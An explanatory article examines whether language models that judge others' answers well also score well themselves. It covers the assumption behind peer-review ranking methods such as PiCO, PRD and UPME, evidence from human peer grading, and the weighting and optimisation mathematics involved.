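# The consistency assumption in peer review among language models: do better judges also give better answers?

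## What does the consistency assumption claim?

The consistency assumption is that large language models which judge others' answers more accurately also tend to receive higher scores for their own answers. Some methods for ranking models rely on this assumption. In these methods, the models answer the same questions and then judge one another's answers, with no human marking. If the assumption is true, a ranking procedure can use the scores to work out which models' verdicts to trust, because high scorers tend to be better judges.

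### Ranking models without human labels

Ranking models on arithmetic is easy because there is an answer key. Most of what people ask chatbots has no answer key. Two good letters of complaint, for example, may look nothing alike. The usual solution is to ask people which reply is better. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors put a question to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the reply they prefer. In *PiCO*, Ning, Yang and colleagues (2025) accept such votes as the gold standard but object that they are expensive to collect. The Arena data they worked with took about 33,000 human annotations, and a newly released model starts with no votes. Tests with answer keys are cheaper to run, but they cover a narrow range of tasks, and their questions can leak into the models' training data.

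*PiCO* replaces the voters with the models themselves. Every model in the *pool*, the set of models taking part, answers every question. The procedure then removes the models' names, shuffles the answers and shows them two at a time to other models in the pool, which pick the better answer or declare a tie. Each choice is a *pairwise comparison*, and a model making one is a *reviewer*.

Suppose the pool has four models, A, B, C and D, and the question is how to get red wine out of a white cotton shirt. C and D compare the answers from A and B. C votes for A's answer and D votes for B's. If every vote counts the same, A and B are tied. If C's vote counts for 0.9 and D's for 0.3, A gets 0.9 points and B gets 0.3. These values are the *reviewer weights* (w), and a model's total points over all questions and pairings are its *response score* (G). The final ranking orders the models by response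 score.

Peer review can weight all reviewers equally. In *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), 12 models wrote 420 questions, answered all of them and graded one another's answers from 1 to 10 with the names hidden. Excluding the grades models gave themselves, there were 55,440 grades, and the ranking used their plain averages. A plain average requires no assumption about which reviewers judge well, but it counts a reviewer that guesses as much as one that reads closely. Weights could fix that, but the obvious way to set them is to check each reviewer's verdicts against human labels, which the method is meant to avoid. The consistency assumption removes the need for those labels by treating each model's own score as evidence of how well it judges.

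### The two parts of the assumption

Ning and colleagues state the assumption as "the ability and score of the model usually have consistency". They mean that stronger models evaluate others' answers more accurately than weaker ones do, and also achieve higher scores. They illustrate this with three scholars, a, b and c, in descending order of ability. Ideally, the scores of their submissions fall in the same order, and when a prefers b's work to c's, b should receive a vote with a's high weight. *UPME* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to models that answer questions about images. It lists as separate numbered statements that high-level models judge with more confidence and accuracy, and that a model's ability and its score generally agree.

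Either of these two claims can be true without the other. They are easy to confuse, partly because *PiCO* uses a single number, w, both for how able a model is and for how much its verdicts should count.

If every reviewer in a pool picks the better answer 80% of the time, with independent errors, the better models collect more votes over enough questions, so scores rise with ability. But because all the reviewers are equally accurate, giving some of them more weight would not help. In a second pool, the stronger models are more accurate judges, but every reviewer favors long answers. The wordiest model may then score highest whether or not its answers are good, so the scores can be wrong even though stronger models judge better. Margalit and colleagues warn of this kind of failure, noting that a group of models could agree with one another without their judgments tracking correctness.

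"Ability" also needs a definition. Ning and colleagues use a human ranking of the models as the ground truth, and people produce that ranking by comparing the models' answers. Ability here therefore means *answering ability*, which is how good a model's own answers are by a trusted standard. *Judging ability* is how often a model's verdicts match such a standard. The first statement links judging ability to answering ability, and the second links answering ability to the response score. A method that weights reviewers by score relies on both links.

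The word "usually" means that the assumption describes a tendency across the pool and allows for exceptions. Researchers measure such tendencies with correlation coefficients, which run from −1 to 1. The Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. The Spearman correlation compares only their rank orders. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) explains that it therefore reaches 1 whenever one quantity always rises with the other, even if by uneven amounts.

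If better judges tend to give better answers, and models that give better answers tend to receive higher scores, it doesn't follow that better judges tend to receive higher scores. If judging ability has a Pearson correlation of *a* with answering ability, and answering ability has a correlation of *b* with the response score, then the correlation between judging ability and response score can be as low as *ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)). When *a* and *b* are both 0.7, this minimum is 0.49 − 0.51, or roughly zero. When both are 0.9, it is 0.62. Weighting by score relies on the correlation between judging ability and response score, so the first two correlations must be quite strong to guarantee much about it.

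### Claims that are easy to confuse with it

Statements like "models that answer well also judge well" are used for several different claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The *ranking-level link* compares models with each other. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, call it generation-evaluation consistency. They rank a set of models by how a *reference judge*, a strong model whose verdicts serve as the standard, rates their answers. They then rank the same models by how often their own verdicts on pairs of answers agree with the reference judge's. The link is the correlation, typically Spearman's, between the two rankings.

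The *question-level link* concerns one model at a time. It exists if the model judges other models' answers better on the questions it answers correctly itself. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) records, for each question, whether the model answers correctly and whether it correctly marks another model's answer as right or wrong.

Another version of the assumption is that a given model is as good at judging as it is at answering. This is hard to test because random guessing gets about half of right-or-wrong verdicts correct but almost no open questions, so a score of 70% doesn't mean the same thing on both tasks. A related claim avoids this problem because it concerns only whether a model accepts its own work. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) tests this by having a model produce a response, such as a funnier version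 of a sentence, and then asking the same model whether the response is in fact funnier. A model can pass this test by giving a wrong answer and then accepting it.

Liu and colleagues note that the ranking-level link can be strong even when individual models are inconsistent with themselves, because only the models' relative order has to match. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose four models each answer 100 questions with known answers. Each model then judges one answer from another model for each question.

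| Model | Own answers correct | Verdicts correct | Verdicts correct where own answer was right | Verdicts correct where own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 63 of 90 (70%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| B | 80 | 65 | 52 of 80 (65%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| C | 70 | 60 | 42 of 70 (60%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| D | 60 | 55 | 33 of 60 (55%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |

The order is the same in both of the first two columns of figures, so the ranking-level link is perfect. The question-level link is absent: knowing the answer to a question makes no difference to how well any of these models judges it. And every model gets fewer verdicts right than answers, with the largest shortfall in the best model. (Something like this could happen if the stronger models were simply more careful readers across the board.)

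The reverse can also happen. Suppose one model answers 80% of questions correctly, and judges with 70% accuracy on the questions it answers correctly and 40% on the rest, so 64% of its verdicts are right overall. A second model answers only 60% correctly but judges with 80% and 50% accuracy on those two groups, so 68% of its verdicts are right. The second model is the better judge even though it answers fewer questions correctly and both models judge better on questions they can answer.

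Peer review with one weight per reviewer depends on the ranking-level link. The weight is the same for every question, so the method could not use a question-level link even if one existed. It also doesn't matter how much worse each model judges than it answers, as long as the weights put the reviewers in the right order. But a ranking-level link found with a reference judge does not establish the whole assumption, because a peer-review method has only the pool's own votes, and those votes must also track answering ability.

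### Why the link is plausible

The basic argument is that answering and judging draw on the same knowledge. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, find an early version in Kocmi and Federmann's work on translation: a model that can translate may well be able to tell a good translation from a bad one. Lin and colleagues observe that researchers often choose judge models by their rank on leaderboards that score answers. The studies that tested the idea disagree.

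*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) turns the argument into a simple mathematical model of a judge that has no reference answer. The judge can rely only on its own ability to solve the problem, so it in effect solves the question again and checks whether the candidate answer matches its own. Suppose each question has four possible answers, and a judge that gets it wrong is equally likely to choose any of the three wrong ones. A judge that solves 90% of the questions will accept a correct answer 90% of the time and an incorrect one only when it has made the same mistake, about 3% of the time. For a judge that solves half the questions, the figures are 50% and 17%. At 25%, which is pure guessing, the judge accepts correct and incorrect answers equally often, so its verdict is worthless. If judges work this way, both the ranking-level and the question-level link follow almost automatically.

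Zhang and colleagues give an example that fits the assumption. The question was where the seated person was in a photograph of a baseball game. The reviewer, Claude 3 Haiku, could not answer it, and preferred an answer from a model that had found no seated person. The human annotators preferred the answer that placed the person outside the field.

The picture depends on conditions that peer review may not meet. *Competence, Not Accuracy* restricts it to questions with a single right answer and no marking guide, but peer review is attractive mainly for open-ended questions. The picture also assumes that mistakes are evenly spread, which may not be true of models that learned from similar data. If two models tend to make the same error, each will approve of the other's wrong answer.

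### Why it might fail

Answering can require things that judging does not. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) formally distinguishes judging, where a model only has to decide whether a given response is valid, from answering, where it also has to choose among the many valid responses. A model writing a letter of complaint, for example, has to settle on one of perhaps a thousand acceptable letters.

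Models can also judge wrongly for reasons that aren't obviously a lack of knowledge about the question. They are known to favour longer answers, answers in certain positions and answers from models in their own family. *S2J* (2025) calls the share of problems that a model can solve but judges wrongly the "solve-to-judge gap". That share would be zero if judging were just solving the problem again and comparing answers.

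A reviewer also doesn't always need to know the answer. If the prompt contains it, the reviewer only has to compare two texts, and *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) argues that the judge's own ability then hardly matters. This is relevant to *PiCO*, whose appendix includes a version of the reviewer prompt with a reference answer for questions in areas like mathematics and logic.

Even without a reference, comparing two answers may be easier than writing one. Chehbouni and colleagues report this as a common defence of using models as judges on tasks where they are weak, although they think that weakness at a task may undermine a model's judging of it. The defence is a problem for the consistency assumption, because the easier it is to compare answers, the smaller the difference in accuracy between strong and weak reviewers is likely to be, and the less useful a model's own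 score is for deciding how much its verdicts should count.

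## Where does the idea come from, and does it hold among people?

The mathematics of weighting people by their own standing comes from chess. In a tournament where everybody plays everybody, a win usually earns one point and a draw half a point. *Spectral Ranking* (Vigna, 2009) traces an alternative to the Austrian player Oscar Gelbfuhs, who proposed in 1873 to give each player the summed scores of the opponents they had beaten, plus half the scores of those they had drawn with, and then to repeat the calculation with the new scores. Edmund Landau noticed in 1895 that the final order depends on how many times the calculation is repeated. He looked for scores that repeating the calculation would not change, apart from their overall scale. In linear algebra, such a set of scores is an *eigenvector* of the table of results.

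The choice of method can change a ranking a lot. Sinn and Ziegler (2022), in *Landau on Chess Tournaments and Google's PageRank*, repeat an example by the statistician Maurice Kendall in which the lowest scorer of six players has only one win, against the strongest player. Recalculating the scores twice moves that player up to third place.

Other fields reinvented the idea. In 1949 John Seeley applied it to popularity, treating people as more popular if those who like them are themselves well liked. PageRank, the formula behind Google's original search engine, gives a web page a high score if high-scoring pages link to it. EigenTrust, published in 2003, applies the idea to file-sharing networks, where users rate one another and ratings from users with higher trust scores count more.

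These methods don't all need the same justification. A win over a strong chess player is good evidence of skill because strong players are hard to beat, whether or not they are good judges of chess. But a mark from a strong student should count for more than a mark from a weak one only if strong students mark more accurately.

### PeerRank

Walsh (2014), in *The PeerRank Method for Peer Assessment*, makes that assumption openly. His rule, which a method called PRD later adapted to language models, is for students who mark one another's exams. Write Aᵢⱼ for the mark between 0 and 1 that student *j* gives student *i*, and Xᵢ for student *i*'s final grade. PeerRank looks for grades that satisfy

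Xᵢ = Σⱼ XⱼAᵢⱼ / Σⱼ Xⱼ

for all students at once. Each grade is the average of the marks a student receives, weighted by the grades of the students who gave them. Because the grades appear on both sides, the procedure starts from plain averages and repeatedly moves each grade part of the way towards its weighted average, until nothing changes. The result is an eigenvector of the table of marks.

Suppose Ann and Ben are good students who give full marks to themselves and each other and zero to Cal, while Cal gives everyone full marks. The plain averages are 1 for Ann and Ben and 1/3 for Cal. Cal's vote for himself then counts a third as much as Ann's or Ben's vote, so his weighted average is 1/7, and his grade moves part of the way from 1/3 to 1/7. His vote counts for even less in the next round, and his grade keeps falling towards zero.

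This outcome depends on how many good and bad students there are, though Walsh presents it as what happens in any class that divides this way. If the bad students outnumber the good ones, the bad students' grade settles at 1 minus the ratio of good students to bad. With one good student and three like Cal, the bad students each end up with 2/3.

Walsh proves that the rule has five properties:

- Final grades stay between 0 and 1.
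- If everyone gives a student the same mark, that mark is the student's grade.
- Any combination of final grades is possible.
- Every student's marks can affect the result.
- Swapping two students, along with the marks they give and receive, swaps their grades.

A plain average has all five properties too, so they show that PeerRank is well behaved but not that its weights are right. Walsh also points out some properties that PeerRank lacks. Students can change their own grades through the marks they give, and a higher mark can lower the grade of the student who receives it if more of that student's support then comes from poor graders.

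Walsh tested on simulated classes, usually of ten students, in which each student's probability of marking a question correctly equalled that student's true grade. The simulation therefore assumed that better students are better graders. He tested a generalised version of the rule that also rewards students for giving marks close to the final grades. When true grades averaged 70% and the class had at least five students, the typical error was under 5 percentage points, at most half the error from plain averaging.

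The weighting probably contributes little even to this gain. If all the students are close to 70%, they are about equally accurate, so their weights are nearly the same. They accept 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so the marks they give average 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, and reweighting hardly changes that. But with Walsh's settings, the final grade is halfway between the weighted average and a score for how closely the student's marks agree with the final grades. A rough calculation puts that agreement score at 84%, which brings the final grade to 71%, so the reward for agreement happens to cancel out the graders' harshness.

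### Do better students grade better?

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argue that the skills needed to do something well are often the same ones needed to recognise when you or someone else has done it well. They gave 84 Cornell students a 20-question grammar test. Some weeks later, the 17 students from the bottom quarter and the 19 from the top quarter each graded five classmates' tests by estimating how many answers were right. The top group's estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.66 on average, compared with 0.37 for the bottom group. The top group was off by about 1.8 questions per test and the bottom group by about 3.5.

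This supports the link between answering and judging, but the comparison leaves out the middle half of the class, so it probably makes the link look stronger than it is across all students. Grammar is also a favourable case for finding the link. Kruger and Dunning note that in other areas people can understand something without being able to do it well, as with the many basketball coaches who know the game very well but can't dunk.

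The paper is better known for finding that the weakest students greatly overestimate themselves, and the main statistical objection is to that finding. Students in the bottom quarter outperform only 12.5% of their peers on average (Fortune, 2023). They have little room to guess too low, so inaccurate guesses will mostly be too high. Kruger and Dunning reply that this effect alone would make the top quarter's errors as large as the bottom quarter's, but the top quarter's errors were much smaller.

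They also ran an experiment with logic puzzles. Bottom-quarter students who received a short training packet then correctly judged whether their earlier answers were right or wrong for 9.3 out of 10 puzzles on average, compared with 3.5 for those without training. This suggests that learning to solve the puzzles made the students better at judging answers, though here they were judging their own. The objection doesn't affect the grammar-grading result, because those students were estimating other people's scores and both groups graded tests with the same average and spread.

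A real link might still be too weak to improve grades. Piech, Do and colleagues (2013), in *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs*, tested this with 63,199 peer grades from two runs of an online course on human–computer interaction, with 7,240 students in total. In their basic model, the mark that grader *v* gives to submission *u* comes from a normal distribution:

mark ~ N(sᵤ + bᵥ, 1/τᵥ)

Here sᵤ is the submission's true score, bᵥ is the grader's *bias* (how generous or harsh the grader tends to be), and τᵥ is the grader's *reliability*. The higher the reliability, the less the grader's marks scatter. The first model estimates a separate reliability for each grader. The third ties it to the grader's own score, sᵥ:

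τᵥ = θ₁sᵥ + θ₀

The numbers θ₁ and θ₀ are the same for everyone. If θ₁ is positive, graders with higher scores have more influence on the estimated grades, as in PeerRank.

To measure accuracy, Piech and colleagues used a few submissions, each graded by about 160 students, and treated each submission's average grade as its true grade. They then checked how closely each method could match that average using four randomly chosen grades.

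| Method | Typical error, first run (percentage points) | Typical error, second run (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the four grades | 7.95 | 6.43 |
| Correcting for bias only | 5.42 | 4.84 |
| Bias, plus a separate reliability for each grader | 5.40 | 4.81 |
| Bias, plus reliability tied to the grader's own score | 5.30 | 4.73 |

Tying reliability to the grader's score improved the predictions by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Correcting for bias produced around 95% of the total improvement. Part of the remaining gain may be purely statistical, because two shared numbers are easier to estimate from a handful of grades than a separate number for every student.

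Students with better homework grades were generally more reliable graders, but those with the very highest grades were less accurate than those who had done very well. "Accurate" here means close to the consensus of other students, so a top student who noticed something most others had missed would count as wrong.

Sajjadi, Alamgir and von Luxburg (2015), in *Peer Grading in a Course on Algorithms and Data Structures*, compared students' grading with that of teaching assistants, who graded all the same work. Among 219 students at the University of Hamburg, the correlation between a student's grading error and homework score was only −0.10, where a negative figure means that better students made smaller errors. Students did the homework in groups, so the exam was a better measure of what each of them knew. The correlation between grading error and exam grade was −0.28, which is still weak,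 as exam grades accounted for about 8% of the variation in grading error. Using exam grades to set the graders' reliability gave no significant improvement over a plain average.

The students had a sample solution while grading, which may have helped the weaker ones most. In some cases, most of the graders missed the same serious mistake, and reweighting their marks could do little to correct for that.

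*Improving essay peer grading accuracy in MOOCs using personalized weights* (García-Martínez, Cerezo and colleagues, 2024) tested PeerRank on 91 essays from an online philosophy course, each graded by three students and the instructor. The plain average of the students' marks had a correlation of 0.52 with the instructor's grades. PeerRank did no better, at 0.51, and its generalised version did worse, at 0.38. Weighting each student's marks by that student's average score on the course's multiple-choice quizzes raised the correlation to 0.74.

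Both PeerRank and the quiz method give more weight to students who seem to know more, but the quizzes have an answer key, while PeerRank relies on the peers' own marks. The result suggests that students who know more do grade better, but that three classmates' opinions of an essay are a poor way to identify those students. The size of the improvement is surprising, though, because average quiz marks ranged from about 30 to 100, so even the weakest student's mark counted for roughly a third as much as the strongest's. The result would be worth checking in a larger course.

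According to *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (2022), peer-assessment systems in education usually take the average or the median of the grades, so most of them don't weight the graders.

### Do eminent scholars write better reviews?

Ning and colleagues take their example of three scholars from academic peer review, where, they write, abler scholars carry more weight as evaluators and also achieve more. Academics may well give more weight to abler scholars' reviews, but that doesn't show that those reviews are better.

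Editors at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* score every review from 1 to 5. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, compared these scores with the backgrounds of 306 reviewers, who had written 2,856 reviews of 1,484 manuscripts. Neither academic rank nor having led a grant-funded project predicted the quality of a review. Working at a university hospital did predict it, and in some comparisons sitting on an editorial board or reviewing grant applications did too.

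All the factors together barely predicted which reviews were better. Given one better and one worse review, the statistical model would pick the better one only 52% or 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Callaham and Tercier also summarise four earlier studies. The largest one they describe in detail, by Black and colleagues (1998), examined reviews of 420 manuscripts at the *BMJ*. Reviewers under 40 and those with training in epidemiology or statistics wrote better reviews, but these factors explained only 2% of the variation in quality. Academic appointments and publication experience made no difference. A 1993 study of 201 reviewers likewise found that prolific authors were no better at reviewing, although reviewers from top-ranked institutions were. In a 1985 study, review quality was lowest among reviewers with high academic rank and a reputation as leaders in their field.

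These studies only roughly test whether better researchers are better judges of research. Rank and age are rough measures of research ability, and senior academics may have less time for reviewing. The editors scored the quality of the reviews, not whether the reviewers were right about the papers. Journals also stop using bad reviewers (only 7% of the reviews in Callaham and Tercier's study were unsatisfactory), which would make any link between ability and reviewing harder to see. Still, if academic standing were a good guide to the quality of someone's reviews, these studies would probably have found more sign of it.

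Overall, the human evidence supports a weak version of the assumption. People who know more about a subject tend to be somewhat better at judging others' work in it, most clearly when answers are either right or wrong and the judges differ widely in knowledge. But the link is weak enough that weighting people's judgments by their own results is often little better than taking a plain average, especially when those results are themselves their peers' opinions.

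## How is the assumption turned into an optimisation over weights and scores?

Weighting reviewers by their own scores is circular, because a model's score depends on how much its reviewers' verdicts count, which depends on the reviewers' scores. Walsh dealt with the same problem for students by recalculating their grades until they stopped changing. Li, Patel and Du (2023) applied this procedure to language models in *PRD*, and Ning and colleagues then replaced the recalculation with an optimisation.

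### Repeated reweighting

Li and colleagues first give every reviewer the same weight. They then calculate each model's win rate, counting a tie as half a win, and rescale the win rates into reviewer weights for the next round. They repeat this until the scores settle. They weight reviewers by win rate because they assume that models that give better answers are also better judges, which is the consistency assumption under another name.

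An invented example shows what reweighting does. Four models mark one another's answers. To keep the arithmetic simple, they give marks between 0 and 1 instead of picking winners, and no model marks itself.

| Answers by | Mark from A | Mark from B | Mark from C | Mark from D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| B | 0.6 | – | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | – | 0.6 | 1.4 |
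| D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | – | 0.7 |

With equal weights, B ranks first. Dividing each reviewer's total by the largest total gives new weights of 0.95 for A, 1 for B, 0.70 for C and 0.35 for D. A's new score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 1.495, and B's is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.35 = 1.305, so A now ranks first. Further rounds move the numbers up and down a little, but A stays ahead.

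| Round | Weights of A, B, C, D | Scores of A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.90, 2.00, 1.40, 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.95, 1, 0.70, 0.35 | 1.495, 1.305, 0.99, 0.60 |
| 3 | 1, 0.87, 0.66, 0.40 | 1.37, 1.34, 0.99, 0.57 |
| 4 | 1, 0.98, 0.72, 0.42 | 1.52, 1.40, 1.04, 0.61 |
| Settled | 1, 0.94, 0.70, 0.41 | 1.46, 1.38, 1.02, 0.60 |

The order changed because of D's weight. C gives A and B the same mark, so C's weight doesn't affect which of them leads. B gives A 0.9 and A gives B only 0.6, which puts A ahead by 0.3 if both reviewers have full weight. D marks B 0.4 higher than A. At full weight, that difference puts B ahead by 0.1. At a weight of 0.35, it adds only 0.14 to B's side, so A leads. If A and B both keep a weight of 1, A leads whenever D's weight is below 0.75.

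The procedure treats D as a poor judge only because D's own answers receive low marks. The marks D gives don't show that it judges poorly. If D were the most careful judge of the four, the reweighting would have moved the ranking in the wrong direction.

Once the weights settle, each score is about 1.46 times the matching weight, so another round does not change the proportions. The settled weights are an eigenvector of the table of marks, like Landau's chess scores. They are also a *self-consistent solution*, meaning a set of weights that agree with the scores they produce.

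The rescaling method affects the result. Li and colleagues subtract the lowest win rate from every model's win rate before turning them into weights, so the last-placed model gets a weight of zero. With the marks above, D would lose its vote after the first round, and the lead would then alternate indefinitely between A and B. The example is harsher than their own setting in one respect, because they let models review their own answers. They report that removing those self-reviews made the results worse.

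### How PiCO collects the verdicts

For *PiCO*, Ning and colleagues used a pool of 15 models, mostly small open ones from 2023 such as Vicuna-13B and Alpaca-13B, along with GPT-3.5 Turbo. After the models answer the questions, five randomly chosen reviewers judge each anonymous pair of answers, giving only a verdict. Each reviewer sees the pair in both orders, because models tend to favour answers in a particular position, and the data include both verdicts.

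The algorithm in the appendix goes through every possible pair of models, which means 105 pairs per question for 15 models. On MT-Bench, a test set of 80 questions, using five reviewers per pair requires 42,000 reviews, each done in two orders.

The paper, which Ning and colleagues first released in February 2024 and last revised a year later, is less clear about whether models may review themselves. According to an earlier version, a model may evaluate its own answers without knowing that they are its own. But the algorithm in that version excludes every verdict by either of the two models being compared. The final version keeps the algorithm and drops the sentence about self-review, so Ning and colleagues probably intended to exclude self-reviews. Allowing them could affect the ranking, because a model that favours its own answers would raise its score and, as a result, its weight.

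### The score and the objective

Each verdict goes into the data as a record of four things: the two answers, which of them won, and the weight of the reviewer. The response score of model *j* is

Gⱼ = Σ 1{Aᵢʲ > Aᵢᵏ} · wₛ

Here Aᵢʲ is model *j*'s answer to question *i*, and Aᵢᵏ is the answer from its opponent, model *k*. The expression 1{Aᵢʲ > Aᵢᵏ} equals 1 if reviewer *s* preferred *j*'s answer and 0 otherwise. The reviewer's weight, wₛ, must be above 0 and at most 1. The sum covers all reviews that include one of *j*'s answers. In this basic form, a tie adds 0 to both models' scores, the same as a loss.

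Because a reviewer has the same weight on every question, the formula can be written more simply. Let Nⱼₛ be the number of times that reviewer *s* voted for model *j*. Then

Gⱼ = Σₛ Nⱼₛ · wₛ

The optimisation uses only this table of vote counts, which has 15 rows and 15 columns however many questions there are. The calculation therefore takes little compute, but the table doesn't record which answers each reviewer voted for. If two reviewers each vote for Vicuna 300 times, the table looks the same whether they chose the same 300 answers or completely different ones, so the method can't reward a reviewer for agreeing with the others on particular questions.

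Ning and colleagues then choose the weights that make the consistency between weights and scores as large as possible:

choose w to maximise r(G, w)

They measure consistency with the Pearson correlation,

r(G, w) = Σⱼ (Gⱼ − Ḡ)(wⱼ − w̄) / √( Σⱼ (Gⱼ − Ḡ)² · Σⱼ (wⱼ − w̄)² )

where Ḡ is the average score and w̄ the average weight. The correlation is high when the models with above-average scores also have above-average weights, roughly in proportion. They describe this as a straightforward way to test the idea and say that other measures of consistency might work better.

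Raising model C's weight moves C up the list of weights and gives more points to every model C voted for, which changes the list of scores. An ordinary correlation compares two fixed lists, but here the scores are computed from the weights. This dependence makes it possible to fit the weights without human labels. It also means that a high correlation is partly a result of the optimisation, so it can't by itself confirm that better judges get better scores.

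The program starts with random weights. It computes the scores, adjusts the weights to increase the correlation, and repeats these two steps until the correlation stops improving. The verdicts stay fixed, so no model has to read anything again.

In the four-model example, the correlation between the weights and the scores is already 0.96 in the second round of reweighting. Once the weights settle, it is exactly 1, because every score is the same multiple of its weight. Repeated reweighting therefore ends at a point that also maximises *PiCO*'s objective. But the Pearson correlation stays the same if all the weights are multiplied by a positive constant or have the same constant added to them, so other sets of weights can also reach 1, and they may rank the models differently.

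The objective is undefined when all the weights are equal, because the weights then have no variation to correlate with the scores and the formula divides zero by zero. The optimisation therefore searches only among unequal weights, even when the reviewers are equally good.

### Elo and rank scores

Beating a strong model is more impressive than beating a weak one, but the basic score counts all wins equally. The appendix to *PiCO* gives two alternatives that each replace the 1 or 0 in the formula with a number that depends on the opponent.

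The first is Elo, the rating system used in chess. It starts with an expected result for model *j* against model *k*:

Eⱼₖ = 1 / (1 + 10^((Gₖ − Gⱼ)/400))

The model then receives 1 − Eⱼₖ for a win, 0.5 − Eⱼₖ for a tie and −Eⱼₖ for a loss, multiplied by the reviewer's weight. Before weighting, a win against an equal opponent adds 0.5 and a loss subtracts 0.5, because the expected result is 0.5. Against an opponent rated 400 points higher, a win adds about 0.91 and a loss subtracts about 0.09. A tie with a stronger model also raises the score.

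The published scores suggest that the program doesn't apply Elo in the usual way. On the Chatbot Arena questions, Ning and colleagues list GPT-3.5 at 9,205 points and Alpaca-13B at −14,204, more than 10,000 points below the next-lowest model. Such gaps can't build up in an ordinary Elo system, because a model rated far below its opponents loses almost no points when they beat it. The program presumably adds up many adjustments without updating the ratings in between, which would make the scores closer to a plain balance of wins and losses.

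The second alternative uses the models' current ranks. A win scores 1 + (rank(j) − rank(k))/200, a tie scores 0.5 and a loss scores 0. If rank 1 is the best, a model in tenth place that beats the leader gets 1.045 points, again multiplied by the reviewer's weight. With 15 models, the adjustment is at most 7%, so the main change from the basic score is that ties now count as half a win.

Both versions make the circularity slightly worse. The points for a win depend on the current scores or ranks, which depend on the weights, so the table of vote counts is no longer enough for the calculation.

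### Dropping the weakest reviewers

A low weight reduces a bad reviewer's influence but doesn't remove it, and a pool may contain many bad reviewers. *PiCO* therefore adds an elimination loop. After the weights have settled, the program removes the model with the lowest response score from the list of reviewers. It then fits the weights again using the remaining reviewers' verdicts, removes the new lowest scorer, and repeats this until 60% of the models have been removed as reviewers. The removed models stay in the ranking, and the remaining reviewers continue to judge their answers.

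With 15 models, 60% means removing nine and keeping six. Ning and colleagues say the program can learn this cut-off without human labels, because the average training loss, which measures how badly the weights and scores fit together, is lowest after nine removals. However, the final rankings in their appendix mark ten models as eliminated, leaving five. Either way, the lowest loss only shows where the weights and scores fit together best, which doesn't directly show which reviewers judge well.

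Elimination relies on the consistency assumption a second time, and more heavily. It permanently removes a low scorer's vote, whereas reweighting leaves the model some influence and lets it regain more if the scores change. In the four-model example, removing D puts A ahead of B by 1.6 points to 1.3, even if the other three models have equal weights. Elimination removes a lot of noise if low scorers are poor judges, but the pool loses one of its better reviewers if one of them is a good judge that writes poor answers.

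When the program combines elimination with the ban on self-review, surviving models can also end up with fewer reviews than eliminated ones. If six reviewers remain, all six can judge a pair of answers from eliminated models, but at most five can vote for a surviving model, because it can't review its own answers. If every remaining reviewer judged every pair it was allowed to, each surviving model would take part in 65 reviews per question, and each eliminated model in 78. The basic score adds up wins without dividing by the number of reviews, so the stronger models would have a sixth fewer chances to earn points. This probably matters little for models that are far apart, but it could reverse the order of two models near the cut-off. Elo scores are less affected because losses also subtract points.

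### UPME and questions about images

Zhang and colleagues change both the reviewing and the fitting for models that can read images. *UPME* starts from pictures with no questions attached. In each round, the program picks a reviewer and two other models at random. The reviewer writes a question about a picture, the other two models answer it, and the reviewer compares their answers.

Reviewers write the questions themselves, which is meant to limit them to things they can judge. Claude 3 Haiku had misjudged the answers about the seated person in the baseball photograph, but when it wrote its own question, asking what position the player was playing, its verdict on the answers matched the human one. But if weak reviewers ask only about things they can judge, their accuracy should move closer to that of the strong reviewers, leaving less for the weights to correct. A weak reviewer may also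 write questions that are too easy to distinguish between two good models.

*PiCO*'s single verdict becomes a score with three parts:

S = 0.4 · correctness + 0.4 · visual reasoning + 0.2 · image–text similarity

For correctness, the better answer gets 1, the worse one gets 0, and each gets 0.5 in a tie. For visual reasoning, the reviewer considers how well each answer describes the picture, locates the objects in it, explains how they relate and reasons about them, whether or not the answer is correct. The similarity score comes from CLIP, a separate model that measures how closely a text matches an image. CLIP can read only 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so the program splits longer answers into overlapping segments and averages their scores. Padding an answer with irrelevant text should therefore lower its similarity.

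Suppose a reviewer judges the first answer correct and the second wrong, and calls their visual reasoning a tie. If the answers have CLIP scores of 0.30 and 0.25, and a tie in visual reasoning also counts as 0.5, the first answer scores 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.06 = 0.66 and the second scores 0 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25. The CLIP part would be the same for any reviewer, so a fifth of the formula does not depend on the reviewer's judgment, even though the reviewer's weight multiplies all of it.

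Zhang and colleagues chose the values 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 by intuition and then compared them with three other settings. The Pearson correlation with the human-labelled benchmark stayed between 0.93 and 0.94, but the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.72 to 0.94. There were only six models, so swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking lowers the Spearman correlation to 0.94. *UPME* runs without human labels, but this comparison used them, and tuning the values for a new task in the same way would also require some.

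The response score again adds up the verdicts, each multiplied by the reviewer's weight:

Ĝⱼ = Σᵢ Σₖ Σᵣ S(i, j, k, r) · wᵣ

*i* is the image, *k* is the opponent and *r* is the reviewer, which cannot be *j* or *k*. S(i, j, k, r) is the three-part score that *r* gives to *j*'s answer. The standard experiment used 25 images and 1,500 judgments, the exact number needed for each of the six models to review every pair of the other five on every image.

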